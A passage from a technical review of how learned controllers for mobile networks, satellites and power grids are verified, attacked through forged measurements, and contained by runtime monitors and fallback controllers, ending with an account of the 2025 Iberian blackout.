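for every x in the operating range and every s within the budget, where d is the largest acceptable change in the action. In the base-station example, this would cover users anywhere in the cell instead of only at 120 and 80 metres. It can also check that an action moves in the right direction, for instance that Aurora doesn't send faster when more data are lost. Applied to Aurora, Pensieve and a controller for wireless resources, the tool found counterexamples that would matter in operation, but also ran into the limits of current verifiers. And a policy that gives nearly the same answer for x and x + s may still be giving a bad answer to both.

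If a policy is verified only after training and fails, the engineer may have to train a new one, which may fail too. *Canopy* (2024) describes a method that verifies the policy during training and produces a congestion controller with a certificate of its properties.

Power-system researchers began with classifiers. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, studied networks that label a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe, on test grids with 9, 14 and 162 nodes. They used *mixed-integer programming*, which gives each neuron a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether its input is negative or positive. An optimiser then searches the combinations. Their method finds the range of inputs that a network labels safe, and crafted inputs that change the label. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) adds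 the grid's equations as constraints, which can exclude physically impossible inputs. However, a label that stays constant over a range of inputs can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labelled every point safe would be perfectly robust, even though some points are unsafe.

### From one decision to a trajectory

Most of these proofs concern a single decision, and the effect of many decisions depends on the controlled system. Suppose a forged reading can add at most 0.1 to a deviation at each step. If the system shrinks existing deviations by 10% per step, the total deviation never exceeds 1. If it enlarges them by 10% per step, the same bound on each decision allows the total to pass 100 within 50 steps.

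A verifier can check several decisions in a row by chaining copies of the policy, with a model of how each action affects the next observation. Each copy makes the network larger, and five copies of Aurora have 240 hidden neurons. Looseness in the bounds can also compound. The polytope bound on h₁ + h₂ was 1.5 times the true maximum, and if an error of that size multiplied at each step, the bound after ten steps would be about 58 times the true maximum.

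*Bounded model checking* looks for a failure within k steps of a permitted initial state, so it can't rule out later failures. To prove that Aurora eventually raises its rate when conditions are excellent, Amir and colleagues used *k-induction*, which looks for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which conditions are excellent and the rate doesn't rise. An endless failure would contain such a run, so if none exists, Aurora can't fail endlessly. Two steps were enough to prove this property, and five were enough for the one about poor conditions. Aurora can therefore lower its rate once in excellent conditions but can't go two steps in a row without raising it, so its behavior over time is better than its worst single decision would suggest.

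A one-step proof can also cover an unlimited future if engineers can find a set of states that all satisfy the safety limits and from which the controller always keeps the system in the set at the next step. A system that starts in the set then never leaves it. The safety certificates in the competition are neural networks that describe such sets, but only for systems with two to six state variables. The grid in Pan and colleagues' study has 59 line flows among its variables.

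### Bounds on lost reward

To bound harm over a whole trajectory, researchers often measure it as lost reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* for this purpose. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. The adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations that an attacker can present when the true state is s, such as all readings within ε of the true ones. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. The model therefore covers forged measurements, but not jamming or cut lines.

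Let δ be the largest share of the policy's action probabilities that the attacker can shift in any state. If a policy chooses action A 70% of the time and the attacker can lower this to 60% in favour of action B, the share in that state is 0.1. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and R and that each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. A wrong action can then cost at most the whole future reward, R/(1 − γ), and the attacker causes one with probability at most δ at each step. Adding up the discounted steps gives

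lost reward ≤ δ × R/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δR/(1 − γ)².

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form with a different constant. The bound is very conservative. With γ = 0.99, a policy's maximum return is 100R and the bound on its loss is 10,000δR, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 1%. For a deterministic policy, δ is either 0 or 1, so changing its decision in a single state makes the bound useless. The actual loss can be far smaller, as it was when attacks changed nearly all the decisions of Broda-Milian and colleagues' battery agent.

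The bound is more useful as a guide to training. *Robust policy training* adds a penalty to the usual objective and minimises

−(expected reward) + κ × average over visited states of [largest change in the policy's action probabilities within B(s)],

where κ sets how much robustness matters relative to reward. A gradient attack can estimate the largest change but may miss it, while interval or polytope bounds give a value that the true change can't exceed. Unlike the adversarial training used for power allocation, this penalty discourages any change within the budget, not just errors on particular crafted inputs. It still gives no certificate by itself, because training averages over the states it visits and the bound requires the worst state of all. Amiri (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds explicit safety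 constraints and reports over 80% fewer violations under attack, but that is a test result, not a bound.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward more directly. The operator adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it, which blurs the effect of small forgeries. If the total reward reaches some target with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

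Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the limit on the attacker's changes over the whole run, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The operator doesn't need a model of the plant, because they can estimate p from ordinary runs.

The guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. If p is 95% and the attacker changes each observation by a tenth of σ, then over 100 steps B/σ is 1 and the guaranteed probability is 74%. That probability falls to 48% over a day of five-minute grid decisions and to 0.2% over a week. The added noise may also lower p.

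Total reward can hide the event that matters, such as the loss of fairness in Le and colleagues' scheduler. In *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) calculate the probability of specific events, such as a collision or trains arriving in the wrong order. They combine several cooperating policies into one joint policy and model only the states that this policy can reach. A *model checker* then computes the event's probability from the transition probabilities. They tested the method on small factory, railway and resource-sharing problems, with and without filters meant to remove the attacker's changes.

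This result covers whole trajectories and includes the filter's own mistakes. But it holds only against the one-step fast gradient sign method applied in every state, not against every change within the budget. Obtaining the result also requires a finite model with known transition probabilities, which nobody has for a busy mobile network.

### Objections to relying on proof

An operator who accepts only proven policies may reject good ones, since a proof can fail simply because the bound was loose. Better verifiers reduce this problem, and so does training a network to be easier to verify, but that training can make the network less accurate. In one group of image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, networks trained for a perturbation budget of 2/255 per pixel value classified about 84% of unaltered images correctly, while networks of the same design trained for 8/255 classified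 only 57% correctly. Across six such networks, 5% of the proof attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

The set of permitted changes may also be wrong. A proof for errors of up to 0.3 metres does not cover an error of 0.5 metres. Aviv and colleagues' attack on satellite schedulers forged nothing, so even a perfect bound against false observations would not have stopped it. The set can also be too large if it includes physically impossible combinations of readings.

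Defenders of proof can answer that a bound at least has explicit assumptions, and that an engineer can look for the largest budget at which the proof still works. In the two-neuron example, interval bounds prove that the power limit holds for errors of up to 0.875 metres and polytope bounds for about 1.16 metres, while the true margin is 1.75 metres. If a tester then found a violation at 1.8 metres, the margin would be known to lie between about 1.16 and 1.8 metres. Neither proof nor testing alone gives both ends of that range, unless the proof is exact.

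A proof about a trajectory also depends on the model of the plant. The drone problem replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs hold for the imitation. Engineers can add an error margin to the model and prove the property for every plant within that margin, but the bounds are then looser. Amir and colleagues largely avoided the problem for Aurora by placing few restrictions on how the computer network could respond. Their model requires consecutive observations to share the same recent history, but lets the newest measurement take any value consistent with the stated conditions. Little in the model could therefore be wrong, but they could prove only properties that hold however the computer network behaves within those conditions.

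Some limits are much easier to prove than those in these examples. If a base station rescales excessive powers or its neural network ends in a softmax layer, a one-line proof shows that total power stays within 500 mW for every observation, whatever the size of the neural network.

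## The view that the policy should be contained rather than trusted

Rescaling keeps a base station's power within its limit whatever the policy decides. Supporters of containment want the same for limits that one line of code can't enforce, such as keeping every cell in an area below its maximum load for the next hour. They leave the learned policy unverified and put a small mechanism between it and the network, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

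*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how this approach saved an F-16. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that a crash was imminent, levelled the wings and pulled up. It only had to work out whether the aircraft could still pull up in time, not predict what the pilot would do. The same arrangement can supervise a neural network instead of a pilot.

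### Replacing the controller or correcting its actions

The Simplex architecture pairs the unverified policy with a simpler, verified fallback controller. The policy normally runs the system, and a runtime monitor checks each action it proposes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the monitor hands control to the fallback if the action could lead, within one step, to a state from which the fallback can't guarantee safety.

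*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes *shielding*, in which the policy still chooses the actions but a filter rejects or changes individual ones. Rescaling a base station's powers is a very simple shield. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more elaborate shield for O-RAN, which stores past decisions that later checks confirmed as safe. When a new action looks doubtful, the shield reuses the stored decision from the most similar situation.

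Retraining a policy can invalidate evidence from both testing and proof, and containment avoids this problem. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety argument for containment doesn't get harder as the policy grows, and engineers needn't repeat it after an update. But they see containment as a way to add confidence, and still expect engineers to have some confidence in the policy itself. The argument also depends on the monitor and fallback running correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes an operating-system fault that crashes one of them and leaves the system unprotected.

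A policy can also come to rely on its shield. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version, a filter replaced each unrecoverable action with a good one, and the network learned from the replacement. The resulting networks attempted an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received a penalty for such actions attempted none. An operator who trains a policy behind a shield should therefore also test it in simulation without the shield, to see how often the shield will have to act.

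### Why the monitor must act early

When to switch to the fallback depends on three sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state within the stated limits. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system within those limits from then on. The *trigger set* contains the states in which the monitor does not override the policy, and it must lie inside the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues call the first the "constraint set" and the second the "safe set". Their example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the limit because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

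A cell's load can behave in the same way. Let x be the load above its target, scaled so that the cell is overloaded when x exceeds 1. Suppose that users who fail to connect keep trying, so that any excess grows by half in each step unless the controller corrects it:

x_next = 1.5x + u.

The fallback can remove up to 0.4 per step (u = −0.4). The learned policy can add or remove up to 0.1. The table shows what happens if the fallback takes over at different loads and always removes as much as it can.

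| Load at takeover | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The fallback reduces the load only if 1.5x − 0.4 is less than x, so x must be below 0.8. A monitor that switches to the fallback at 0.9 acts while the cell is still within its limit, but the cell becomes overloaded two steps later.

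Even a trigger at 0.8 is too late, because the policy acts between checks. From a load of x, its worst action leads to a load of 1.5x + 0.1. This stays at or below 0.8 only if x is at most about 0.47, so the trigger must be set at that level, less than halfway to the limit. If the monitor's data arrive one step late, the policy can take two bad actions before the switch, and the trigger must drop to about 0.24.

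A monitor can allow the policy more freedom if it checks the proposed action as well as the state. At a load of 0.5, it could let the policy remove 0.1, bringing the load to 0.65, but would switch if the policy tried to add 0.1, bringing the load to 0.85. This check requires an accurate model of how the load responds.

The recoverable set can be written in a line of algebra for one variable, but nobody can write it down for a large power grid. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that it reaches a known safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. The forecast becomes less accurate as the simulated recovery gets longer. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that runtime checks can replace advance verification of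 the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently. Phan and colleagues return control to the policy once a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch within a set number of steps, which prevents constant switching between the two controllers.

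### A wireless scheduler that checks each action

*A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026) applies containment to a simulated scheduler. Thirty devices share four channels, and in each time slot a learned policy chooses which devices transmit. A schedule counts as unsafe if any chosen device's signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) falls below a minimum.

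To make the check fast, the scheduler keeps a graph of which pairs of devices can't transmit together. About a third of all pairs conflict. If the policy's choice includes a conflicting pair, a simple procedure picks a compatible subset of the chosen devices, and only those transmit.

A second mechanism limits how often the check has to correct the policy. The policy has a budget of 8 points and loses 4 each time the check corrects a schedule with several devices. If the budget falls below 6, the scheduler allows only one device per slot until the budget recovers, so one such correction is enough to trigger the restriction.

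| Scheduler | Protection | Packets served in 1,000 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | about 4,000 |
| "Reactive" | Conflict check | 2,300–2,700 |
| "Proactive" (the proposed design) | Conflict check and budget | about 1,000 |

The proposed scheduler served only a quarter as many packets as the unconstrained one, although the abstract describes "minimal performance degradation". It left about one decision in 1,000 unrestricted. A rule that served one waiting device per slot would have done equally well without any learning.

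Most of the avoidable loss of throughput comes from the budget. Ibrahim and Nordin criticise reactive methods for acting only after harm has occurred. Yet their own reactive scheduler, like the proposed one, executes only schedules that have passed the check, and it served more than twice as many packets. They deliberately set a tight budget and expect a looser one to raise throughput, but they do not report testing this.

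The loss caused by the check itself is hard to judge, because the figure of 4,000 probably includes transmissions that interference would ruin. A third of pairs conflict, so four devices chosen at random would all be compatible only about 8% of the time.

The check also proves less than the paper claims, because it tests devices only in pairs, while interference adds up across all the devices transmitting. Suppose every device has a channel gain of 1, the noise is 0.1 and the minimum SINR is 0.5. Two devices transmitting together each get 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so no pair conflicts. With four transmitting, each gets 1/3.1, or about 0.32, and all four fail. Computing the SINR for the whole schedule would catch such failures with little extra computation.

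Checking each policy separately can also miss harm that several policies cause together. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two controllers on real 5G software with a simulated radio link. One enlarged a slice's share of spectrum to keep its delays short. The other treated the spare capacity as waste and cut the total to save energy, which made the delays grow again. Each worked properly alone, but together they cut another slice's throughput by 40–55%.

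Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put an arbiter between the controllers and the network. It accepts a change only if the result respects fixed limits, the setting hasn't changed too recently, and the change is large enough to matter. With the arbiter in place, the protected slice met its delay target no more often than before, but the other slice's loss fell to 0.3%. Both controllers followed hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well the arbiter would work with a learned policy. But its checks don't depend on how a controller reaches its decisions, so they would be the same for a neural network.

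### When the monitor's own inputs are false

The arguments so far assume that the monitor knows the true state of the system, as Phan and colleagues state explicitly. But in a mobile network, the monitor may rely on the same phone reports as the policy, and an attacker who falsifies them can mislead both. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the same warning about safety filters that share a corrupted camera stream with the controller they supervise.

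The location of the monitor also matters. Lu and colleagues place runtime shields and fallback controllers in O-RAN's faster controller. If a monitor there reads from the shared database, one malicious application with write access could cause both the policy and the monitor to make errors. Chiejina and colleagues' attacker used such access against the jamming detector.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out how many false measurements a monitor can tolerate. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results come from a linear, simulated model of cell load. Its reasoning is useful more widely, but the numbers below apply only to that model.

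Redundant counters can let a monitor determine the true load even when one counter is false. Suppose two counters measure the load of one cell and read 0.3 and 0.9, and at most one is false. The monitor can't tell which reading is correct. If a third counter also reads 0.3, the load must be 0.3, because two counters can't both be false. Tolerating one false counter therefore takes three counters, so that one remains after any two are removed.

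In a network, the monitor can also use a model of how load moves between neighbouring cells, so it may not need a counter in every cell. Al-Eryani's model is

x_next = Ax + Bu + w and y = Cx + v + a.

Here x lists the load deviations of the cells, u the control actions and w the disturbances. The measurements y are the correct sensor readings Cx plus noise v and the attacker's changes a. The attacker can change up to q measurement channels by any amount, but it cannot switch channels over time. The matrix H selects the quantities that matter for safety, and the network is safe as long as every entry of Hx stays within its limit.

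The condition is that, for every set Γ of 2q channels,

N(A, C without Γ) ⊆ ker H.

The left side contains the state differences that never show up on the remaining channels, and ker H contains the differences that do not affect safety. The condition therefore requires the safety-relevant state to remain observable after any 2q channels are removed.

Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to guarantee safety whatever the policy does, if the monitor switches only after the state has left the trigger set. The proof of necessity also assumes that the policy can drive the network into the states that the monitor can't distinguish. In a six-cell example with controls in only one or two cells, the policy couldn't do this, so a network that fails the condition isn't always in danger.

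The number of corrupt channels the monitor can tolerate depends on the choice of H. In the six-cell example, it tolerates one if every cell must stay within its limit, two if only one particular cell matters, and three if only the total load matters. An operator shouldn't choose a weaker safety requirement just to raise this number. If one cell is 1.5 above its target and the other five are each 0.3 below, the total deviation is zero, but the first cell is overloaded.

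### Safety or availability

When the condition fails, the same measurements can fit both a safe state and an unsafe one, so the monitor must either risk missing a real danger or hand over control when there may be no danger. Al-Eryani compared several monitors under one simulated attack, in which a load deviation above 1 counted as unsafe.

| When the monitor switches | Fallback begins | Largest deviation |
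|---|---|---|
| When one matching state, which the attacker can select, passes the trigger | Never | 52.9 |
| When an ordinary least-squares estimate passes the trigger | Step 14 | 0.770 |
| When the matching states disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| When the worst matching state passes the trigger | Step 13 | 0.580 |

Al-Eryani recommends the last rule. It can't miss a danger as long as the true state is among those that fit the measurements, and it lets the policy run longer than a monitor that switches at the first disagreement. However, the monitor estimates the state at the start of a window of measurements, so it has to project that estimate forward to the present. Without this projection, it switched at step 18, two steps after the network had become unsafe.

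The least-squares monitor, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, also kept the network safe in this test. One attack on one model can't show that it would always do so, but the result shows that an ordinary monitor can still work when the condition isn't met.

Even with the recommended monitor, an attacker can trigger the fallback while the network is still safe by making a dangerous state look possible. The attack then reduces service rather than safety, which is often a good trade, but the operator has to account for the lost service. If the fallback keeps control permanently, as in the traditional Simplex design, one successful deception disables the learned policy until someone restores it. If control returns to the policy automatically, a single deception causes less loss, but the attacker can repeat it.

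### Counters that the attacker can't change

The condition so far assumes the attacker can corrupt any of the channels, but an attacker who controls phones can't change a counter that the base station computes itself. Al-Eryani therefore divides the measurements into phone reports and trusted counters. The six-cell example has six channels of phone reports, and the table shows how many of them can be corrupt at once.

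| Trusted counters | Do they determine the state alone? | Tolerable corrupt phone channels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | 6 |
| 5 | Yes | 6 |

Adding a third counter raises the number of cells whose load can be worked out from one to all six, so the monitor does not need data from the phones. The resulting design rule is to install enough trusted counters to determine the safety-relevant state without that data. An operator can use a model of the network to check before deployment that there are enough counters.

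The position of the counters matters as much as their number. According to Al-Eryani's own placement calculation, two counters are enough in this ring of cells if they are in adjacent cells, but not if they are on opposite sides. If load shifts from the left half of the ring to the right half, the changes can cancel out at both opposite cells, so their counters don't register the shift. Adjacent counters might be the worse choice in a network with a different layout, so the operator has to calculate the positions.

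"Trusted" is also a matter of degree, since a base station may correctly compute an average from false phone reports. In one configuration, the monitor still worked when the attacker could shift every phone-derived channel by up to about 0.13, but not when the shift could reach 1. An operator can use such a figure to specify how strictly the base station must limit the effect of phone reports.

### Allowing for noise

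Measurements are noisy, so several slightly different states will always fit them, even without an attack. The monitor needs a large enough gap between normal operation and the trigger to allow for this uncertainty.

Let γ be the *observability margin*, the smallest change in the remaining measurements, after the removal of the worst 2q channels, for each unit of change in the safety-relevant state. A larger γ means that dangerous differences are easier to see. Let v̄ be the most noise that can occur over the monitor's window, measured as the square root of the sum of its squares. Two states that fit the same measurements can each differ from them by up to v̄, and hence from each other by up to 2v̄. Their safety-relevant parts can therefore differ by at most

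D = 2v̄/γ.

Suppose that the policy should be free to run whenever the true deviation is at most τ₀, and the monitor switches at τ. To avoid unnecessary switches, the gap τ − τ₀ must be at least D, which gives the condition

γ ≥ 2v̄/(τ − τ₀).

In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, τ₀ is 0.20 and τ is 0.30, so the gap between τ₀ and τ is 0.1. The largest tolerable noise is 0.913 × 0.1/2, or about 0.046.

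| Noise v̄ | Margin needed | Margin available | Worst state the monitor must consider when the true deviation is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.913 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.913 | 0.42 |

With noise of 0.1, the monitor may have to allow for a deviation of 0.42 when the true one is 0.20. That is above the trigger of 0.30, so the monitor switches to the fallback unnecessarily. This doesn't reduce safety, because the monitor still allows for the worst state consistent with the measurements. The operator could prevent these unnecessary switches by raising the trigger to 0.42, but a higher trigger gives the fallback less time to recover, and the trigger has to stay well inside the recoverable set.

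The margin is also more reliable than a yes-or-no test of the condition. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from 400 samples of simulated data, with an error of 0.14%, the yes-or-no test showed that the monitor could tolerate three corrupt channels, when the true number was one. The estimation errors had made some hidden differences appear barely observable, though any real noise would have covered them. An operator who reports how many corrupt channels a monitor tolerates should also state the smallest margin that counts as observable.

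This monitor isn't ready for use in a network. The version in the tables tries every combination of corrupt channels, which would be too slow for O-RAN's faster controller. A faster method can be used to check in about three minutes whether a 500-cell network meets the noiseless condition, but it doesn't monitor the network in real time. Al-Eryani also warns that an attacker who keeps changing which channels are corrupt can defeat monitors that withstand a fixed set.

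### When there is no safe fallback

Simplex requires a controller that can always bring the system to safety, and some systems have none. A car can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. A power grid has no equally simple fallback, because doing nothing is dangerous if a line is already overloaded. If a line failure has made a blackout unavoidable, switching controllers will not help, even when the monitor detects the danger correctly.

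Some shields deal with this by ending the run. The one in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) filters actions only inside its certified set of states, and stops or resets the system outside it. This is acceptable while a policy trains in a simulator, but operators cannot reset a city's electricity supply to an earlier state.

A fallback can also be too weak. Al-Eryani tested an attacker who creates real demand, much as Aviv and colleagues' attacker did with satellites. In a simulation of cell load, the fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added up to two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five. The monitor received the true load and switched to the fallback correctly each time. Similarly, the fallback in the one-variable example can remove only 0.4 per step, so if real demand adds 0.45, even a cell that starts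 exactly on target becomes overloaded.

Other systems have a safe fallback, but using it disrupts service. The shield in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents collisions between drones by making a drone hover and stop transmitting. It relies partly on messages that report the distances between drones. An attacker who could forge those messages could interrupt communication with a false warning.

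An operator can estimate how much forced fallback is tolerable. Suppose that a learned policy carries 10% more traffic than the conventional controller it replaced, while the fallback carries 30% less. If f is the share of time spent in fallback, the gain and loss balance when

10 × (1 − f) = 30 × f,

which gives f = 25%. An attacker who can keep the fallback running for longer than that leaves the operator worse off than before the policy was installed. If the old conventional controller can itself serve as the fallback, forcing a switch takes away only the 10% gain. But that controller has to be safe in its own right, and it may have to work from the same false measurements.

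## How operating envelopes and failure costs change what a test shows

A mobile broadband network can tolerate far more forced fallback than a power grid, where a short time under a weak controller may start a blackout. The harm from a successful attack also varies between systems, so a 90% attack success rate may be a nuisance in one while 1% is intolerable in another. The table compares typical designs for five uses of learned control, and a particular network may differ.

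| Use | Decision interval | Inputs an attacker can reach | Available fallback | Spread of failure | Reversibility | Unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband power allocation | Milliseconds to seconds | Reported positions, channel measurements | Conventional solver or equal shares | One cell and its neighbours | The next allocation can correct it | Lost Mbit/s |
| Slice for emergency calls or grid protection | 1 millisecond to 1 second | Phone reports, the radio channel itself | Reserved capacity, another network | Everyone in the area who depends on the slice | Service returns, but a missed call may do permanent harm | Failed calls, late messages |
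| Satellite beam scheduling | 20 milliseconds | Traffic waiting in other cells | Beams reserved for neglected cells | One cell on the ground | Usually under 0.3 seconds | Seconds without service |
| Grid switching | 5 minutes | Measured generation, demand and line flows | Human dispatcher, protection relays | One town to several countries | Hours, or longer if equipment breaks | Energy not supplied |
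| Traffic signals | About 10 seconds | Vehicles' reports | Fixed timetable | One junction and nearby streets | Minutes for a queue, never for a serious injury | Vehicle-hours of delay, injuries |

How often a controller makes decisions can by itself change what an attack's success rate means. If an attack spoils 10% of a satellite's decisions, a ground cell loses about a tenth of its turns, in gaps of a few hundredths of a second. On a power grid, the same rate means about 29 bad decisions a day, any one of which could overload a line for hours.

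The first two uses can share a base station and a neural network. An attack that delays a tenth of all packets slows some downloads and may also delay the message that makes a substation disconnect a faulty line.

### What carries over from one controller to another

An attack often works the same way on similar controllers, but its success rate may differ. Aviv and colleagues' satellite study tested one attack on three simulated constellations, ranging from 588 satellites at an altitude of 1,200 kilometres to 3,600 at 530 kilometres. Over 15 decisions, the attack kept victims unserved 97–99% of the time in all three constellations under the KMAX ranking rule, and an average of 78–84% of the time under the learned scheduler. Three more learned schedulers, trained from a different starting point or with different rewards, were about as vulnerable as the first. All these schedulers favour cells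 with a lot of waiting traffic, so a successful attack on one was a good reason to suspect the others.

The effort the attack required varied much more. The next table gives the traffic needed against KMAX as a percentage of the amount needed in the standard setting of 19 cells and five beams.

| Cells per satellite | 4 beams | 5 beams | 10 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90% | 100% | 213% |
| 37 | 49% | 93% | 155% |
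| 61 | 47% | 69% | 96% |

To exclude a victim cell, the attacker needs five other cells to outrank it when there are five beams, and ten when there are ten. Doubling the beams from five to ten therefore roughly doubled the traffic needed in the 19-cell system. Adding cells reduced the traffic needed, probably because more of them already outranked the victim. The success rate stayed within about 1% of its standard value in every setting except 19 cells with ten beams, where it fell by 5%. But the traffic an attacker has to generate differed more than fourfold across the settings, which an operator who compared only success rates would miss.

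Aviv and colleagues ran this comparison only for KMAX, so it doesn't show how a learned scheduler would respond to different numbers of cells and beams. Their list of variations also doesn't include the level of ordinary traffic, which changes every day in a real network.

Defences carried over less well than the attack. One of them stops the satellite from serving the same cell more than three times in a row. With this limit, the share of decisions that left the victim unserved fell from nearly 100% to 56% for KMAX, but only from 92% to 89% for the learned scheduler.

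A test result is most likely to carry over from one controller to another when both receive the same kind of input, respond to it in the same way and operate equally close to their limits. Two satellite schedulers can meet these conditions. A power-allocation network and a grid-switching agent have little in common beyond their use of neural networks, so testing one can provide ideas for testing the other but can't replace that testing.

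### Writing an operating envelope

Even for the same controller, a test result from one condition may not hold in another. In the earlier two-user example, with the users at 120 and 80 metres, changing each report by just over 0.4 metres breaks the 500 mW limit. With both users at 100 metres, the same policy allocates 398 mW, and the forger has to change each report by more than 20 metres to break the limit. At 125 and 75 metres, the policy exceeds the limit without any forgery. The margin from one of these tests is meaningless unless the engineer also states where the users may stand.

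A written operating envelope makes this explicit. For a network controller, it should cover at least load, topology, weather or radio conditions, outages and measurement quality. The limits below are invented examples of how specific an envelope for a grid-switching policy should be.

| Condition | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Load | Demand between 40% and 95% of the yearly peak, changing by at most 3% in five minutes |
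| Topology | The 59 existing lines, at most two switching actions away from the standard configuration |
| Weather | Air temperature between −10 and 35 °C, since hot lines can carry less current |
| Outages | Planned maintenance plus the loss of any one line |
| Measurement quality | Readings less than a minute old, with at most four faulty at once |

The equivalent for a base station would give the number of users, the layout of neighbouring cells, the users' top speed, the number of failed antennas, and the age and error of the CSI. Operators need to measure each of these in service to know when the controller has left its envelope. They also need to decide in advance what happens when it does, such as a switch to the fallback.

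Experiments can help set the limits. Tjhay and colleagues varied how often a new sensor fault began in their simulated grid. With a 20% chance at each step, about one reading was faulty at any time, and the faults changed six of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps. With a new fault at every step, about six readings were faulty at any time, and 34 actions changed per 1,000 steps. The agent performed well at every rate except the highest, so a limit of four faulty readings would be reasonable for this agent and this type of fault, but not for faults that an attacker chooses. The agent was also more sensitive to some readings than others, particularly line flows and the demand at one substation, so an engineer could set stricter limits for those.

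Tests based on ordinary days provide little evidence about the edges of the envelope because extreme conditions rarely coincide. Suppose that each of the five conditions is near its limit for 5% of the year, and that they vary independently. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Two particular conditions would be extreme together for about 260 of those decisions, and three particular conditions for about 13. All five would be extreme together for about one decision every 30 years.

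Real conditions are not independent. A heatwave can raise demand, reduce the current that lines can carry and make equipment fail, so dangerous combinations are probably more common than this calculation suggests. A year of recorded data may still contain few of them.

In a simulator, testers can set the operating conditions. If they use a low and a high value for each of five conditions, they can attack the controller in all 32 combinations. This is a good start, but a switching policy may work at both ends of a range and still fail in the middle. A directed search, such as adaptive stress testing, can look for such failures if testers let it vary the starting conditions as well as the disturbances.

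An envelope can also leave out the condition that turns out to matter, as a large blackout in 2025 illustrates.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. It was the first blackout in which a grid collapsed from excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a panel of European grid operators and regulators, found no single root cause, and none of the factors it identifies involves learned control or an attack.

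French and Spanish operators had earlier damped a series of oscillations in the grid. Their measures also raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range. Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect. Many renewable plants did not respond to changes in voltage, and conventional plants did not control it effectively. Operators could lower the voltage with devices called shunt reactors, but had to switch them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

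In the 20 seconds from 12:32:57, three groups of generators with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts disconnected. The voltage rose further, more generators disconnected, and by 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic systems disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

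The tests of grid agents described earlier would have revealed little about an event like this. The event took 24 seconds, so an agent that acts every five minutes would probably not have acted during it. The competition simulator's automatic protection disconnects overloaded lines, whereas here generators disconnected because of high voltage. An agent could therefore do well in every competition scenario without showing how it would behave in such a collapse. Even a test of voltage limits could have missed the danger if it checked only whether the voltage was within its range, not how close it was to the level at which generators disconnect.

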